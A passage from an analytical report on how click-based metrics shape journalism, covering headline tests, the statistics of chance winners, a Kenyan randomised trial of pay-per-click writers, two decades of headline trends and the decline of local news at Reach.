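For editors outside Upworthy, the 398-platform study is a better guide than the Upworthy archive. It covers far more kinds of publisher, and it found an average effect of zero with large differences between sites, so a rule to "go negative" would help some sites and hurt others. It also weakens the assumption that optimizing for clicks pushes every newsroom towards the same sensational style. Headline tests may reward restraint at a site whose readers want reliable information.

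Advice about style has the same weakness. Longer headlines did better at Upworthy, but shorter ones did very slightly better in a collection of tests from 293 other sites. *Reading dies in complexity* found that readers preferred simple writing across 8,972 headline experiments from The Washington Post in 2021 and 2022. Even within the Upworthy archive, *The Language That Drives Engagement* (Banerjee and Urminsky, 2025) found that earlier research and industry advice identified features that mattered but sometimes got wrong whether they helped or hurt.

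### How often wording predicts the winner

The tests from 293 sites come from Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde (2021), in *Anticipating Attention*. They started with about a million tests by Chartbeat's clients and kept 140,918 that were in English and had a statistically clear winner. They trained a model on three quarters of these tests to predict winners from the headlines' length, vocabulary, sentiment and other features, and checked it on the rest. DeWilde worked at Chartbeat during the study.

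The collection included 4,698 repeated tests, in which publishers tested exactly the same headlines more than once. These repeats help estimate how well any model could do, because the same headline would win each time if wording decided everything.

| Headlines in the test | Picking at random | Model's success | Repeats with the same winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 61% | 74% |
| Three | 33% | 47% | 59% |
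| Four | 25% | 40% | 56% |

When the model chose between two headlines, its accuracy was a little under halfway between chance (50%) and 74%, the rate at which repeated tests agreed. Gligorić's much simpler model, which used only the features in the earlier table and a few others, picked the better Upworthy headline 54.4% of the time, and 58.3% of the time when the gap in clicks was widest.

When the publisher retested the same pair of headlines, the winner changed about a quarter of the time. Some of the retests ran on sister sites, so different readers may explain part of the disagreement. The rest comes from luck and from changes in the news, the page or the time of day.

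Individual features explained very little of a headline's performance. Negative sentiment, surprise, and the words "here" and "this", as in "here's why" and "this is how", were all slightly more common in winning headlines, but none had a correlation with performance above 0.06, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Hagar and colleagues warn that newsrooms could misread what their audiences prefer and adopt ineffective styles.

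Testing is still useful. The median winner had a click-through rate 23% above the average for its test, which in a test of two headlines means about 60% more clicks than the loser. The choice of headline can matter a great deal for one story, even though the reason a headline won may not apply to the next story, so Hagar and colleagues recommend continuing to test instead of relying on general rules. Several newsrooms in the earlier interviews had cut back on testing once they felt they knew the rules.

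### A 39% lead that may be luck

An editor could easily learn a false lesson from one test in the Upworthy archive. The first headline got 19 clicks from 3,017 showings, a click-through rate of 0.63%. The second got 26 clicks from 2,974 showings, or 0.87%, which looks 39% better.

To judge whether luck could explain the gap, assume that the two headlines are equally good. The best estimate of their shared click-through rate is then 45 clicks out of 5,991 showings, or 0.75%. The standard error, which measures how much the gap between two such headlines typically varies by chance, is

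√(0.0075 × 0.9925 × (1/3,017 + 1/2,974)) ≈ 0.0022,

or 0.22 percentage points. The observed gap is 0.24 points. Dividing the gap by the standard error gives a z-score of about 1.1, well short of the 1.96 that researchers usually require. Two equally good headlines would produce a gap at least this large in about 27% of tests.

The method in Parse.ly's manual would make the same data sound much more convincing, giving the second headline about an 86% chance of being truly better. That is a good enough reason to publish it if the editor only has to choose between the two, since doing so takes no extra work. But the calculation doesn't show that the second headline is 39% better, or that its style will win again. If the real difference were as large as it looks, a test would need nearly 20,000 showings of each headline to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

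Suppose a newsroom runs 100 tests of this size and the two headlines in every pair are equally good, though the staff don't know it. Roughly 27 tests will show a lead this large or larger, and the typical winner will appear about 20% better than its rival. If the weekly newsletter lists the most impressive winners, its readers will see only large gains, all due to chance. Each winning headline also differs from its rival in several ways, so staff can attribute the win to any of them, such as a number, a name or the opening word.

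Checking the results repeatedly makes this worse. Upworthy's editors could stop a test at any point, and each check is another chance for one headline to be ahead by luck. A test that should produce a false winner 5% of the time when two headlines are equally good produces one about 14% of the time if the results are checked at five evenly spaced points.

A false lesson can also be hard to unlearn. Once writers believe that explanatory headlines should begin with "how", they may draft every candidate that way, and the tests will no longer compare "how" with anything else. This could be one reason the rules described in Hagar and Diakopoulos's interviews never changed once established, although the interviewees took that stability as a sign that the rules worked.

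Even a headline rule that works can become less effective over time. In the Upworthy data, later headlines drew fewer clicks, and this decline was much larger than the effect of negative words. Robertson and colleagues suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new to readers. Other publishers were copying it by the time clicks declined.

### What a click leaves out

The Upworthy archive doesn't record what visitors did after clicking, so it can't show whether they finished the story, felt misled or came back. Researchers have examined some of these outcomes in separate studies, and not all of the results suggest harm.

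Sharing is the easiest to measure of the outcomes that headline tests miss. Mukherjee, Dutta and De Bruyn (2022), in *Did clickbait crack the code on virality?*, compared 19,386 articles from 27 online publishers and found that people shared clickbait articles far less than other articles on Twitter. By contrast, users of Facebook and Twitter were 1.91 times more likely to share links to negative articles, according to *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), which covers 95,282 articles from four American and British news sites. The strength of this association varied by site and platform. Neither study randomly assigned headlines, so articles that differ in tone may also differ in subject and importance. Still, a newsroom could end up with different headlines if it chose them for shares instead of clicks.

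The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* describes research in which more certain language could increase likes and shares, while emotions that make people feel certain made them less likely to keep reading. A headline test would miss the effect on reading because it records only whether people click.

Trust is harder to study because researchers have to ask people about it. Engaging News Project's *Clickbait Headlines* reports that headlines phrased as questions gave people a worse impression of the headline and the story they expected to read. Headlines that hint at something in the article without revealing it, the style most associated with Upworthy, left people with much the same impressions as traditional headlines.

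The most direct test of wider harm also found none. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust and Learning* (2019) describes an experiment on two groups, one recruited through the paid-survey platform Mechanical Turk and the other through an eye-catching Facebook advertisement. The second group was older and, because its members had clicked on the ad, included people who respond to this kind of appeal.

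Everyone given a political story read the same neutral report on American job figures under one of four headlines. The plain one was "Trump economic policies working", and the clickbait one was "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" The other two reversed the message for readers on the opposite side. Afterwards, participants rated how warmly they felt towards each party, said how much they trusted the media, and answered factual questions about the story.

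The researchers predicted that clickbait would increase hostility between parties, reduce trust in online news and help people remember more, but they found none of these effects in either group. This result, from two very different samples, is good evidence that a single partisan headline on an accurate story does little damage. It is weaker evidence about the repeated use of clickbait, because participants read only one article, its text roughly matched the headline, and the researchers did not measure whether participants would return to the site.

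The same paper describes how Facebook measured regret by tracking how long people spent on a story after clicking. In November 2013, Facebook started showing fewer of the stories that readers left right away. Upworthy had more than 80 million monthly visitors at its peak, but only about 20 million one year after the change. The change may not explain the whole fall, because the headlines were also losing their novelty. Whatever the cause, Upworthy's editors could not have foreseen the fall from their tests, because each test compared headlines only among people who were still visiting.

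## A randomised trial of paying journalists by the click

Headline tests change only a story's headline, so they cannot show what writers would choose to cover if their income depended on clicks. Gawker's writers had that incentive, but they had also chosen to work at a company known for it. To separate the effect of the incentive from the kind of writer it attracts, Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues worked with a Kenyan news site that randomly assigned contracts to its writers (*Incentivizing Engagement*, 2025).

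### The site and its contracts

The site opened in 2014, sold advertising, and published local and national news by freelancers across Kenya. Writers needed no qualifications and chose their own subjects. Editors in Nairobi rejected articles mainly for being dull, plagiarised, too informal or too similar to existing articles on the site. Writers received 100 Kenyan shillings, a little under one US dollar, for each published article.

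On 2 September 2017, the company moved 74 writers to a pay-per-click contract, left 72 on the flat fee, and let another 71 choose between the two. The contracts ran for five months. The company did not tell writers they were in an experiment, and editors did not know who had which contract.

| Pageviews of an article | Flat fee (shillings) | Pay-per-click (shillings) |
|---|---|---|
| 399 | 100 | 0 |
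| 400 | 100 | 50 |
| 800 | 100 | 100 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 150 |
| 9,133 | 100 | 200 |

The company set these rates so that, based on past traffic, the average article would earn the same as before. But under the new contract, 44% of past articles would have earned less than the flat fee, and 27% would have earned nothing.

The trial began during a political crisis. Kenya had held a presidential election on 8 August, and the Supreme Court annulled the result after the opposition leader, Raila Odinga, challenged it. The court ordered a repeat, first set for 17 October, and Odinga withdrew a week before that date. The site's traffic rose steeply before the August vote and fell after the repeat.

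### Fewer articles, more readers

For each measure, the researchers calculated the click-paid writers' change from the previous six months and subtracted the flat-fee writers' change over the same period.

| Measure | Flat-fee average during the trial | Effect of pay-per-click | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles per writer per day | 0.62 | −0.46 | −74% |
| Pageviews per writer per day | 724 | +771 | +107% |
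| Earnings per writer per day (shillings) | 61.7 | −30.2 | −49% |
| Pageviews per article | 1,320 | +3,925 | +297% |
| Earnings per article (shillings) | 100 | +53.5 | +54% |

The company got about twice the pageviews for half the pay. Writers earned more for each article but published so few that their income fell by half. (Balbuzanov and colleagues describe pageviews per article as having tripled, but a rise of 297% is nearly a quadrupling.)

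These percentages don't seem to fit together. If writers published 26% as many articles and each article drew about four times as many readers, total pageviews should have barely changed (0.26 × 3.97 ≈ 1.03), but they doubled.

Much of the mismatch arises because the two groups were publishing at different rates before the trial. In the preceding six months, the writers who would move to pay-per-click published about 74 articles each, against 59 for the others. Chance can easily produce a gap like that. The researchers measured the drop of 0.46 articles a day from this higher starting point, and the 74% comes from dividing that drop by the flat-fee group's lower average. Click-paid writers therefore published more than the 26% of flat-fee writers' output that a 74% drop suggests.

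The per-article figure also covers only the days on which a writer published something, and a day with one article counts as much as a day with ten. The daily totals cover every writer on every day, including the many days with no article. Even for flat-fee writers, multiplying 0.62 articles a day by 1,320 pageviews per article gives 818 pageviews a day, whereas their daily average was 724.

An alternative analysis in the paper's appendix compares the groups during the trial and adjusts for each writer's earlier record. It estimates that click-paid writers published 0.38 fewer articles a day, a 61% drop, and drew 3,571 more pageviews per article. These estimates imply 0.24 articles a day at 4,891 pageviews each, or about 1,170 pageviews a day, reasonably close to the 1,270 that the analysis estimates directly.

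Click-paid writers probably published about two fifths as many articles, each with nearly four times the readers. The rise in total pageviews is less certain than the other results. It is 76% and no longer statistically significant in the alternative analysis, and 73% when the researchers leave out three unusually prolific writers. A few writers greatly influenced the totals. Shortly before the trial, 13 writers were producing half of the site's articles, according to *Media and motivation* (Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström, 2019), an earlier analysis of the same experiment.

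### More politics, less local news

Political stories made up 35% of flat-fee writers' output, and pay-per-click raised that share by 33 percentage points. It also cut the share of local stories by 19 points, from 62% to 43%.

Click-paid writers devoted a larger share of their articles to politics, but they published so much less that this did not mean more political stories. By the alternative estimate of output, 100 flat-fee writers would publish about 62 articles on an average day, of which 22 would be political and 38 local, while 100 click-paid writers would publish about 24, of which 16 would be political and 10 local. These counts are rough because the shares and the totals are different kinds of average, but they suggest that the site lost some political stories and roughly three quarters of its local ones.

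Writers could have produced this shift just by dropping their least popular stories, without changing the rest. That would raise the average number of readers per article but not the total. If the total did rise, writers must also have made the remaining articles more popular or taken readers from their flat-fee colleagues.

The changes in wording were smaller. Negative words won slightly more clicks in Upworthy's headline tests, but the Kenyan writers did not add any to their headlines. They used 17% fewer positive words, or about one fewer in every 19 headlines. The body of the average flat-fee article already had more negative than positive words, and pay-per-click widened that gap by 58%. That is roughly one word in an article of average length, about 213 words, if the researchers' scale counts words per hundred.

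The evidence on toxicity, meaning hateful, harassing or profane language, is weak. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from about 0.004 to 0.008. This increase is not statistically significant in two of the three robustness checks, and in one of them the estimate is almost exactly zero. The change in the tone of article bodies fails one check, while the changes in topic pass all three.

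The site's editors rated articles from 1 to 5 for accuracy, depth, impartiality and style, and the two groups' ratings hardly differed. The 2019 analysis did not find more clickbait either, though its software was trained on clickbait from American and British sites and may have missed Kenyan clickbait. It also found no change in how long readers stayed on the page.

An editor who judges articles one at a time can find nothing wrong with any of them and still publish a site with little local news. The veto that editors in Hagar and Diakopoulos's interviews relied on to block bad headlines doesn't solve this problem, because it can't add missing stories.

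In a more controlled experiment, reported in *The Attention-Information Trade-Off*, Serra-Garcia (2026) hired 149 freelancers to summarise scientific findings. Some could earn a bonus if a reader answered questions about the research correctly, and others if a reader clicked to learn more. The summaries written for clicks again contained less information about the research but no more errors. They raised the share of readers who clicked from 20% to 25%. Among readers who saw only the summary, they lowered the share of questions answered correctly by 6 to 7 percentage points. Summaries that GPT-3.5, a language model, wrote with the same goals showed a similar pattern.

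In a separate experiment, journalists in Germany who were paid for attention wrote more negative and more emotional headlines (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026, *News Consumption in the Digital Age*). Unlike those journalists, the Kenyan writers could also choose their subjects, and their choice of subjects changed the most.

### Paying for one task at the expense of another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained why a reward for one part of a job can damage the rest. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers by their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would try to raise scores by focusing on the basic skills that tests measure and neglecting curiosity and creative thinking, which tests don't measure.

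The same reasoning applies to a writer who divides effort between attracting readers, which the employer can count, and covering local affairs well, which it can't. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on attracting readers, and B₂ the value of a little more effort on local coverage. Let d be the amount of effort on local coverage that the writer gives up for each extra unit spent attracting readers. If the writer doesn't mind risk, the best rate of bonus for attracting readers is

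bonus = B₁ − d × B₂.

If the two tasks don't compete, d is 0 and the employer should pay the full value of the extra readers. If every hour spent on one task comes out of the other, d is 1, and the best bonus is zero when an hour of each is equally valuable. The formula assumes the writer would do some local reporting without a bonus, perhaps out of interest or pride.

Holmstrom and Milgrom go further for jobs in which the work is worthless without the unmeasured part. The best contract is then a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure the other part and the worker is indifferent to risk.

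The Kenyan trial had no group on a fixed wage. A flat fee per article also rewards a countable output, and Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that such piece rates can raise volume at the expense of quality. Pay-per-click replaced the reward for volume with one for pageviews, so part of the fall in output may reflect articles that writers had been producing for the fee. The trial can't show whether salaried writers would have covered more local news than either group.

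### Why cautious writers published less

Balbuzanov and colleagues extend this kind of model by letting writers decide how many articles to write. An article's pageviews equal an average, m, plus whatever the writer's extra effort adds, plus or minus luck. The burden of extra effort per article depends on a number c₁, and each further article is harder to produce than the one before, at a rate that depends on c₂. The flat contract pays 1 per article and the click contract pays 1/m per pageview, so an article with average traffic earns the same under both.

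A flat-fee writer makes no extra effort and publishes 1/(2c₂) articles. A click-paid writer publishes

[1/(2c₂)] × [1 + (1/m²) × (1/(4c₁) − ρσ²/2)],

or none if this is negative. Here ρ measures how much the writer dislikes risk and σ² is the variance of pageviews, a measure of how much luck affects them. The term 1/(4c₁) is the gain from extra effort, and ρσ²/2 is the cost of an unpredictable income. When the cost is larger than the gain, the writer publishes less than on the flat fee. The effort put into each article doesn't depend on ρ, so cautious writers also produce more popular articles.

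All numbers in the following example are invented. Pageviews are given as multiples of the average for a flat-fee article, with m = 1, c₁ = 0.5 and c₂ = 0.05.

| Contract and writer | Articles | Pageviews per article | Total pageviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, any writer | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Pay-per-click, indifferent to risk (ρσ² = 0) | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Pay-per-click, cautious (ρσ² = 1.6) | 7 | 2 | 14 |
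| Pay-per-click, very cautious (ρσ² = 2.4) | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Like the Kenyan writers on average, the cautious writer in the third row publishes less but draws more readers in total. In the model, the click contract is worth about half as much to this writer as the flat fee, after accounting for effort and risk.

The researchers tested the prediction with a survey in which writers rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Writers who avoided risk cut their output sharply, while those who liked it hardly changed theirs. The gain in pageviews per article did not depend on attitude to risk. Only 127 of the 217 writers answered the survey, and they were more active than the rest.

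This could also explain why traffic pay had the opposite effect on output at Gawker, where writers posted more often to improve their chances of a hit. They had salaries, so they lost only the time they spent on a post that flopped, whereas in Kenya an article with 399 pageviews earned nothing.

Balbuzanov and colleagues' model includes only one kind of effort, so it can't predict the move from local news to politics. The move does follow from Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument, under which an employer that pays for readers gets less of what it doesn't measure.

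### The writers who could choose

About 31% of the 71 writers who had a choice took pay-per-click and could not reverse the decision. Pageviews per article rose by 36% in this group, far less than among writers who had no choice. Total pageviews did not change, and earnings fell by about 55%. The share of national stories rose by 8 percentage points, and the share of political stories stayed about the same.

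The group's output fell by 56%, even though more than two thirds of its members were still on the flat fee. This may be partly because writers had to pick a contract before they could submit another article, which could have put off people who wrote only occasionally. In the alternative analysis, however, the fall shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20 articles a day and is no longer statistically significant.

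When writers could choose their contract, many who were good at attracting readers stayed on the flat fee, although choice should in theory match each contract to the people it suits. In the 2019 analysis, willingness to take risks predicted who chose pay-per-click, and past pageviews did not. Only 36 writers had provided enough information for that comparison, but the result fits the model, in which writers choose according to how much risk they can bear. A publisher that offers a choice may therefore lose much of the extra traffic without finding out which writers could have attracted it.

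### How far the results reach

Both groups wrote for the same site, so each could affect the other. Editors often rejected articles that duplicated earlier ones, so a click-paid writer who filed a political story first could keep a flat-fee writer's version off the site. The share of political stories among flat-fee writers fell during the trial, so the 33-point gap between the groups probably overstates how much the click-paid writers changed.

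Balbuzanov and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that some of the extra pageviews may have been drawn away from flat-fee writers' articles. They also found that a larger share of the click-paid writers' readers came from social networks, which suggests that some were new to the site. If every writer were paid by the click, they could not all gain by taking readers from one another, so the rise in traffic would be smaller.

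Click-paid writers probably turned to politics because of the election. Their lead in pageviews was largest in the first three months, when politics dominated the news, and narrowed afterwards. In a quieter year they might have turned to entertainment or crime. They would probably still have moved away from local news, because a story about one county has fewer potential readers than a national one.

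Large shifts in topic also require writers who are free to choose their topics. Many newspapers assign reporters to a court or a city council, and an editor can insist on a story that few people will read. The Kenyan site had no such editor. It also bought articles for about a dollar each from people who could stop writing at any time, so salaried reporters with a traffic bonus might respond differently.

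In their registration of the trial, *Media and Motivation*, Balbuzanov, Gars and Tjernström (2017) planned to have local readers rate articles for political and ethnic bias. They intended to recruit the readers on Mechanical Turk but found only nine Kenyans registered there, so they used word counts and toxicity software instead. In a country whose highest court had just annulled an election, slanted coverage could have done more damage than a change of topic or a shortage of positive words, but the trial provides no direct evidence about it. The registration listed topic choice as an outcome, which is another reason to trust that result more than the ones on tone and toxicity.

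The registered plan also described a smaller fixed fee plus a bonus for each click. The contract the company introduced had no fixed fee, which made it riskier for writers. A contract that kept a smaller fee might have reduced output less.

The trial's five months were long enough to show how writers responded to the contract, but not whether readers would tire of what they produced. The researchers counted pageviews only within a week of publication, so their figures would miss any later loss of readers who wanted local news. They also didn't measure whether the writers' habits lasted. After the trial, the company moved everyone to a revised version of pay-per-click, so no group returned to the flat fee, under which writers might have gone back to covering their own county.

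## How headlines and coverage changed over two decades

Archives of published headlines cover a much longer period than the five months of the Kenyan trial. If dashboards, headline tests and pay tied to traffic have shifted journalistic norms, the same newspapers should write differently after twenty years. Headlines in large English-language collections have indeed become longer, more conversational and more negative. It is much harder to establish that clicks caused the change, or that journalists now consider such headlines better work.

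### Longer, chattier and more negative

In *The evolution of online news headlines*, Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) analysed about 40 million headlines. Some 9 million, dating back to the early 2000s, came from The New York Times, The Guardian, The Times of India and the Australian broadcaster ABC. Another 30 million came from the News on the Web corpus, which covers news sites in 20 countries and starts in 2010. The researchers used Upworthy's headlines as a benchmark for clickbait and the titles of 2.3 million scientific preprints (papers posted online before journal publication) as one for a drier style.

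Software counted the words in each headline and recorded whether it contained a verb, a pronoun or a question word such as "why", whether it was a full sentence or only a noun phrase, and whether its tone was positive or negative. The Guardian's "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt" is in the old telegraphic style. By contrast, an Upworthy headline introduced some women with a hypothesis about sexism and continued, "Then They Made A Bunch Of Pies To Prove It."

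Headlines grew by about a quarter of a word a year, or about five words over two decades. Verbs, pronouns and question words became more common, and negative headlines increased relative to positive ones. Roughly half of The New York Times's headlines were noun phrases in 2000, but that share has since fallen steeply. On many measures, news headlines became less like scientific titles and more like Upworthy headlines.

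Nickl and colleagues found little difference between quality newspapers and tabloids, though they had expected more. They grouped outlets by their ratings on the Ad Fontes Media Bias Chart. The reliable group included The Wall Street Journal and Al Jazeera, and the less reliable group included the Daily Mail, the New York Post and Upworthy. They left out the two lowest categories, so the finding doesn't cover the least reliable sites. Political leaning mattered more, with negative and full-sentence headlines increasing most at right-leaning outlets.

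In *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, Rozado, Hughes and Halberstadt (2022) used language models to label the tone of 23 million headlines that 47 popular American outlets published between 2000 and 2019.

| Emotion in the headline | Change in its share, 2000 to 2019 |
|---|---|
| Fear | +150% |
| Anger | +104% |
| Sadness | +54% |
| Disgust | +29% |
| None (neutral) | −30% |

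Average tone became more negative throughout the period, and did so faster from around 2010. Rozado and colleagues point out that Facebook introduced its "like" button and Twitter its "retweet" button in 2009, and that media companies began testing headlines soon afterwards. But twenty yearly averages are too few to date the acceleration with confidence, and tone was already becoming more negative before dashboards were common.

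The emotion labels are unreliable for any single headline. The model's labels matched those of human raters 39% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing, and the raters agreed with one another only 36% of the time. Averaging hundreds of thousands of headlines a year cancels out random mistakes, as Rozado and colleagues confirmed in a simulation, but not a bias that grows over time. The model was trained on tweets, Reddit posts and television dialogue, among other texts, so it may detect emotion more readily in conversational headlines than in telegraphic ones, and headlines were becoming more conversational. The percentages in the table are therefore rough. The general decline in tone is more certain, because it also appeared in the results of a second model with different training.

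### The same newsrooms or a different mix

An industry average can rise without any newsroom changing its habits. In the invented example below, a sober newspaper and a tabloid together publish 1,000 headlines.

| Invented figures | Sober paper | Tabloid | Negative headlines overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 800 headlines, 20% negative | 200 headlines, 40% negative | 24% |
| Later, if only output changes | 500 headlines, 20% negative | 500 headlines, 40% negative | 30% |
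| Later, if only habits change | 800 headlines, 27% negative | 200 headlines, 42% negative | 30% |

The mix of sites in the News on the Web corpus varies from year to year, which can distort trends in its headlines. The share of full-sentence headlines in the whole corpus rose until 2018 and then fell. Among sites that supplied at least 500 headlines every year, the share rose clearly.

Rozado and colleagues took their outlets from a list of those popular in 2019, and some, such as Breitbart and The Huffington Post, did not exist in 2000. They therefore repeated the analysis with the 18 outlets whose headlines were available for every year, which had published 12.5 million of the headlines, and found similar trends. Tone declined less among right-leaning outlets in this group than in the full sample, so newcomers probably account for part of the change on the right.

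Newsrooms that existed throughout the period did change. But newspapers that were still popular in 2019 may not represent the newspapers of 2000. If those that refused to adapt were more likely to close or lose their readers, the typical newsroom changed less than the surviving ones did.

A newspaper's average style can also change without its older writers changing theirs. The New York Times archive mixes printed articles with online-only ones, so a growing number of web pieces in a newer style would shift the average. A change in subject matter alone is a less likely explanation, since Nickl and colleagues found the same general trends across sections such as world news, US news and sports.

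### Causes other than clicks

Online headlines, unlike printed ones, don't have to fit a column. Nickl and colleagues suggest that cheap digital publishing may have let journalists write more naturally, much as people write more freely in instant messages than they did in telegrams. Articles in The New York Times also became longer over the same period. Scientific titles changed a little in the same direction as headlines, even though scientists aren't paid by the click. However, scientific titles became more positive in tone, while headlines became more negative.

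Real events must explain some of the negativity, because newspapers report more bad news when more bad things happen. In *Inflation in the News*, which covers 175 outlets in 29 European countries from 2017 to 2024, headlines about inflation became more sensational as prices began to rise faster, and less so when inflation was very high.

The best way to control for events is to compare different versions of the same news. Lara Marie Berger of the University of Cologne compared the online and print headlines of major German newspapers and found the online ones more negative and more emotional, according to Capozza and colleagues. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pursuing clicks, though, because online headlines also have to work in a social media feed, without the page around them.

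Search engines and news aggregators could push headlines in yet another direction, because their software decides which stories people see. Capozza and colleagues describe what happened in Russia after a law made aggregators less likely to feature independent outlets. The outlets that lost their places moved to longer articles with longer titles, which suited the aggregators' algorithms less well. Longer headlines therefore can't be attributed to algorithms in general. The change also suggests that these outlets had been writing shorter titles to suit the aggregators, since they stopped when it no longer helped them.

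The long-run trend in headlines only partly matches what drew clicks. Fear increased most in American headlines, yet words of fear lowered clicks at Upworthy, and negative wording made no difference to clicks on average across the 398 platforms described earlier. Longer headlines did slightly better at Upworthy and slightly worse elsewhere. Nickl and colleagues cite research in which journalists who rewrote headlines for an online audience made them longer, with no effect on the click-through rate. Newsrooms may have been copying a style they believed worked, or optimizing for shares, which are driven by different emotions.

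In *Journalism*, a Max Planck Society press release about the study, Nickl attributes the changes to "a process of cultural selection", in which successful wording spreads because writers see more of it and imitate it, sometimes without noticing. In the paper, Nickl and colleagues are more cautious. They acknowledge that random copying can also spread a feature, and that they could only speculate about causes from a record of which headlines appeared when.

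### Style and standards

Most of the grammatical change is hard to call a decline in standards, because a full sentence often tells the reader more than a noun phrase does. Headline writers can use pronouns and question words to withhold information, but counting those words doesn't show whether the article delivers what the headline promises.

*What Makes You CLIC* (Anđelić, Šipek and colleagues, 2025) examines 2,907 headlines that Croatian news sites published between 2000 and 2024. Five volunteers read each headline, and the majority labelled 53% of them clickbait. The share stayed at about half throughout. If the headlines were spread evenly over the years, a sample of this size would almost certainly have revealed a ten-point rise between the first and second halves, though it could have missed a rise of two or three points. The volunteers did not see the articles and agreed with one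 another only moderately. Still, the finding is a useful counterexample from outside the English-language collections, and it raises the possibility that the grammar of clickbait can spread without headlines becoming more misleading.

The long-run studies are good evidence of a lasting change in practice over two decades, at respected newspapers as well as tabloids. A shift in norms would also mean that journalists came to accept the new style as good work, which headlines alone can't show. Some staff in Hagar and Diakopoulos's interviews thought of clickbait as a thing of the past. They may have been right about misleading headlines but underestimated how much of the style they had adopted.

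Increased negativity would matter more than longer sentences if it made the world look worse than it was. Neither of the large studies tested this, because neither compared the tone of headlines with the events they described.

### Clicks and follow-up stories

Evidence that clicks influence coverage is more direct. *News selection criteria in the digital age* (Welbers, Van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2016) covers six months of the print and online editions of five Dutch national newspapers. Its cross-lagged analysis tested whether clicks predicted later coverage and whether coverage predicted later clicks. Storylines that had produced the most-viewed articles were more likely to receive further coverage.

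In interviews with the researchers, however, editors said that choosing stories this way conflicted with their professional norms. They had changed their practice without changing the standards they professed, so the norm shift was incomplete. Christin saw the same mismatch in writers who claimed not to care about pageviews but checked the rankings anyway.

Timing alone can't prove that clicks caused the extra coverage. An important story attracts many readers and also keeps producing developments worth reporting, so it would show the same pattern even in a newsroom that didn't track clicks. To address this problem, Ananya Sen and Pinar Yildirim used rain and power cuts in India, which they argued changed readership without changing the importance of the news. More people stay indoors and go online on rainy days, and fewer people can go online during power cuts.

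Suppose, for illustration, that rain adds 70 clicks to the first article about a story, and that stories that break on rainy days are covered for 0.3 days longer than others. If rain affects coverage only by adding clicks, then 70 extra clicks extend coverage by 0.3 days, or three days for every 700 clicks.

Yildirim said in an interview with Knowledge at Wharton that, at one large Indian newspaper, about 700 additional clicks led to around three more days of coverage and three more articles. The estimate depends on the assumption that rain and power cuts affect coverage only through readers' clicks. But heavy rain can itself be news, and a power cut can slow down the newsroom as well as its readers.

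Clicks had a statistically significant influence on how long the paper pursued hard news, such as politics and business, but not entertainment or sport. Yildirim concluded that readers needn't fear newspapers full of cat pictures, and that traffic data might even increase informative coverage. But Sen and Yildirim measured how long the newspaper stayed with stories it had already started, so their study offers little evidence about which stories it never began. Yildirim also worried about coverage of subjects that matter mainly to minorities, who generate fewer clicks.

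Capozza and colleagues cite research by Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer, which found that stories popular on social media got more coverage in mainstream news, even after allowing for how newsworthy they were. The effect was greater at outlets that relied more on advertising.

Trilling, Dubèl and colleagues (2024) found that articles at five Dutch regional newspapers gained readers when editors placed them prominently or promoted them, but the gains were short-lived, and views did not keep generating more views by themselves. The study covered every click over 13 weeks, about 12 million views of 18,000 articles. It tested the readers' side of a possible loop in which clicks lead to coverage and coverage leads to clicks, so that a small early lead could in theory grow until a few stories crowd out everything else. The results imply that a popular subject takes up more of the paper over time only if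 editors keep choosing it.

### The decline of local stories at Reach

The clearest record of a change in subject matter comes from Reach, Britain's largest publisher of local newspapers. In *The hollowing out of local newspapers*, Bisiani, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) sampled 27 of its titles every month in 2019, 2022 and 2025. According to *Is local news actually hollowing out?*, the researchers checked whether each of the 55,332 articles in the sample was local and whether it was original or shared with other titles. They also tracked articles that meet what they call critical information needs, such as news about crime, health, education and transport.

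Original articles fell from 79.7% to 56.5% of the total between 2019 and 2025, while shared articles rose from about 20% to 43%, according to *Newspapers at risk of becoming 'zombie' titles as local content disappears* (King's College London, 2026). Local coverage fell from 66.5% to 51.5%, and original local reporting on critical needs halved. National and lifestyle articles were more than seven times as likely as locally relevant news to appear in several titles.

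These changes resemble the move away from local news in the Kenyan trial, but Bisiani and colleagues link them to a reorganisation. Reach had moved editorial work out of local offices, first into regional hubs and later into a national Content Hub. It launched the Content Hub in 2024 together with Guten, an AI tool that rewrites stories for use across its titles. Articles shared within one region were still much more local than those shared across the whole group. The panel contains no comparable publisher that kept its local offices, so it can't show how much local news would have disappeared without the reorganisation.

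The restructuring and traffic explanations also partly overlap. Running a lifestyle article in many newspapers costs little more than running it in one, and the article can collect pageviews from all of them, which benefits a company that has set its journalists pageview targets. That incentive could have shaped the reorganisation. But this would have been a corporate decision, and we could infer little from it about whether reporters' own standards changed. A reporter who still regards the local council as essential news can't cover it if the company has given the space to something else.

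Lost revenue can reduce local coverage even without audience metrics. Capozza and colleagues review research on Craigslist, a classified advertising website that took business from American newspapers. The local papers that had depended most on classified ads cut newsroom staff and covered less local politics. Decades before click counts existed, American newspapers also lost readers and advertising when television arrived, and they reduced their local news.

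Losing revenue doesn't always have this result. Broadband reached different parts of Norway at different times, so economists could compare newspapers before and after it arrived. Readers moved online and newspaper revenues fell sharply, partly because most papers published their articles online for free and relied on advertising. Local news outlets cut costs, but they also ran a smaller share of tabloid material and more serious news that readers were less likely to find on other sites.

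## Restricting access to metrics and ending traffic-based pay

Reach set pageview targets for its reporters during part of the period when its local coverage shrank. Its staff had blocked an earlier version in 2015, and in 2026 the company moved away from pageviews. Other publishers kept counting traffic but tried to reduce its influence on individual journalists, either by keeping the figures from reporters or by ending bonuses tied to them.

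| Measure | Who judged it | Evidence | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times withholds traffic figures from most reporters | Petre and Times staff | 23 interviews | Until September 2015 |
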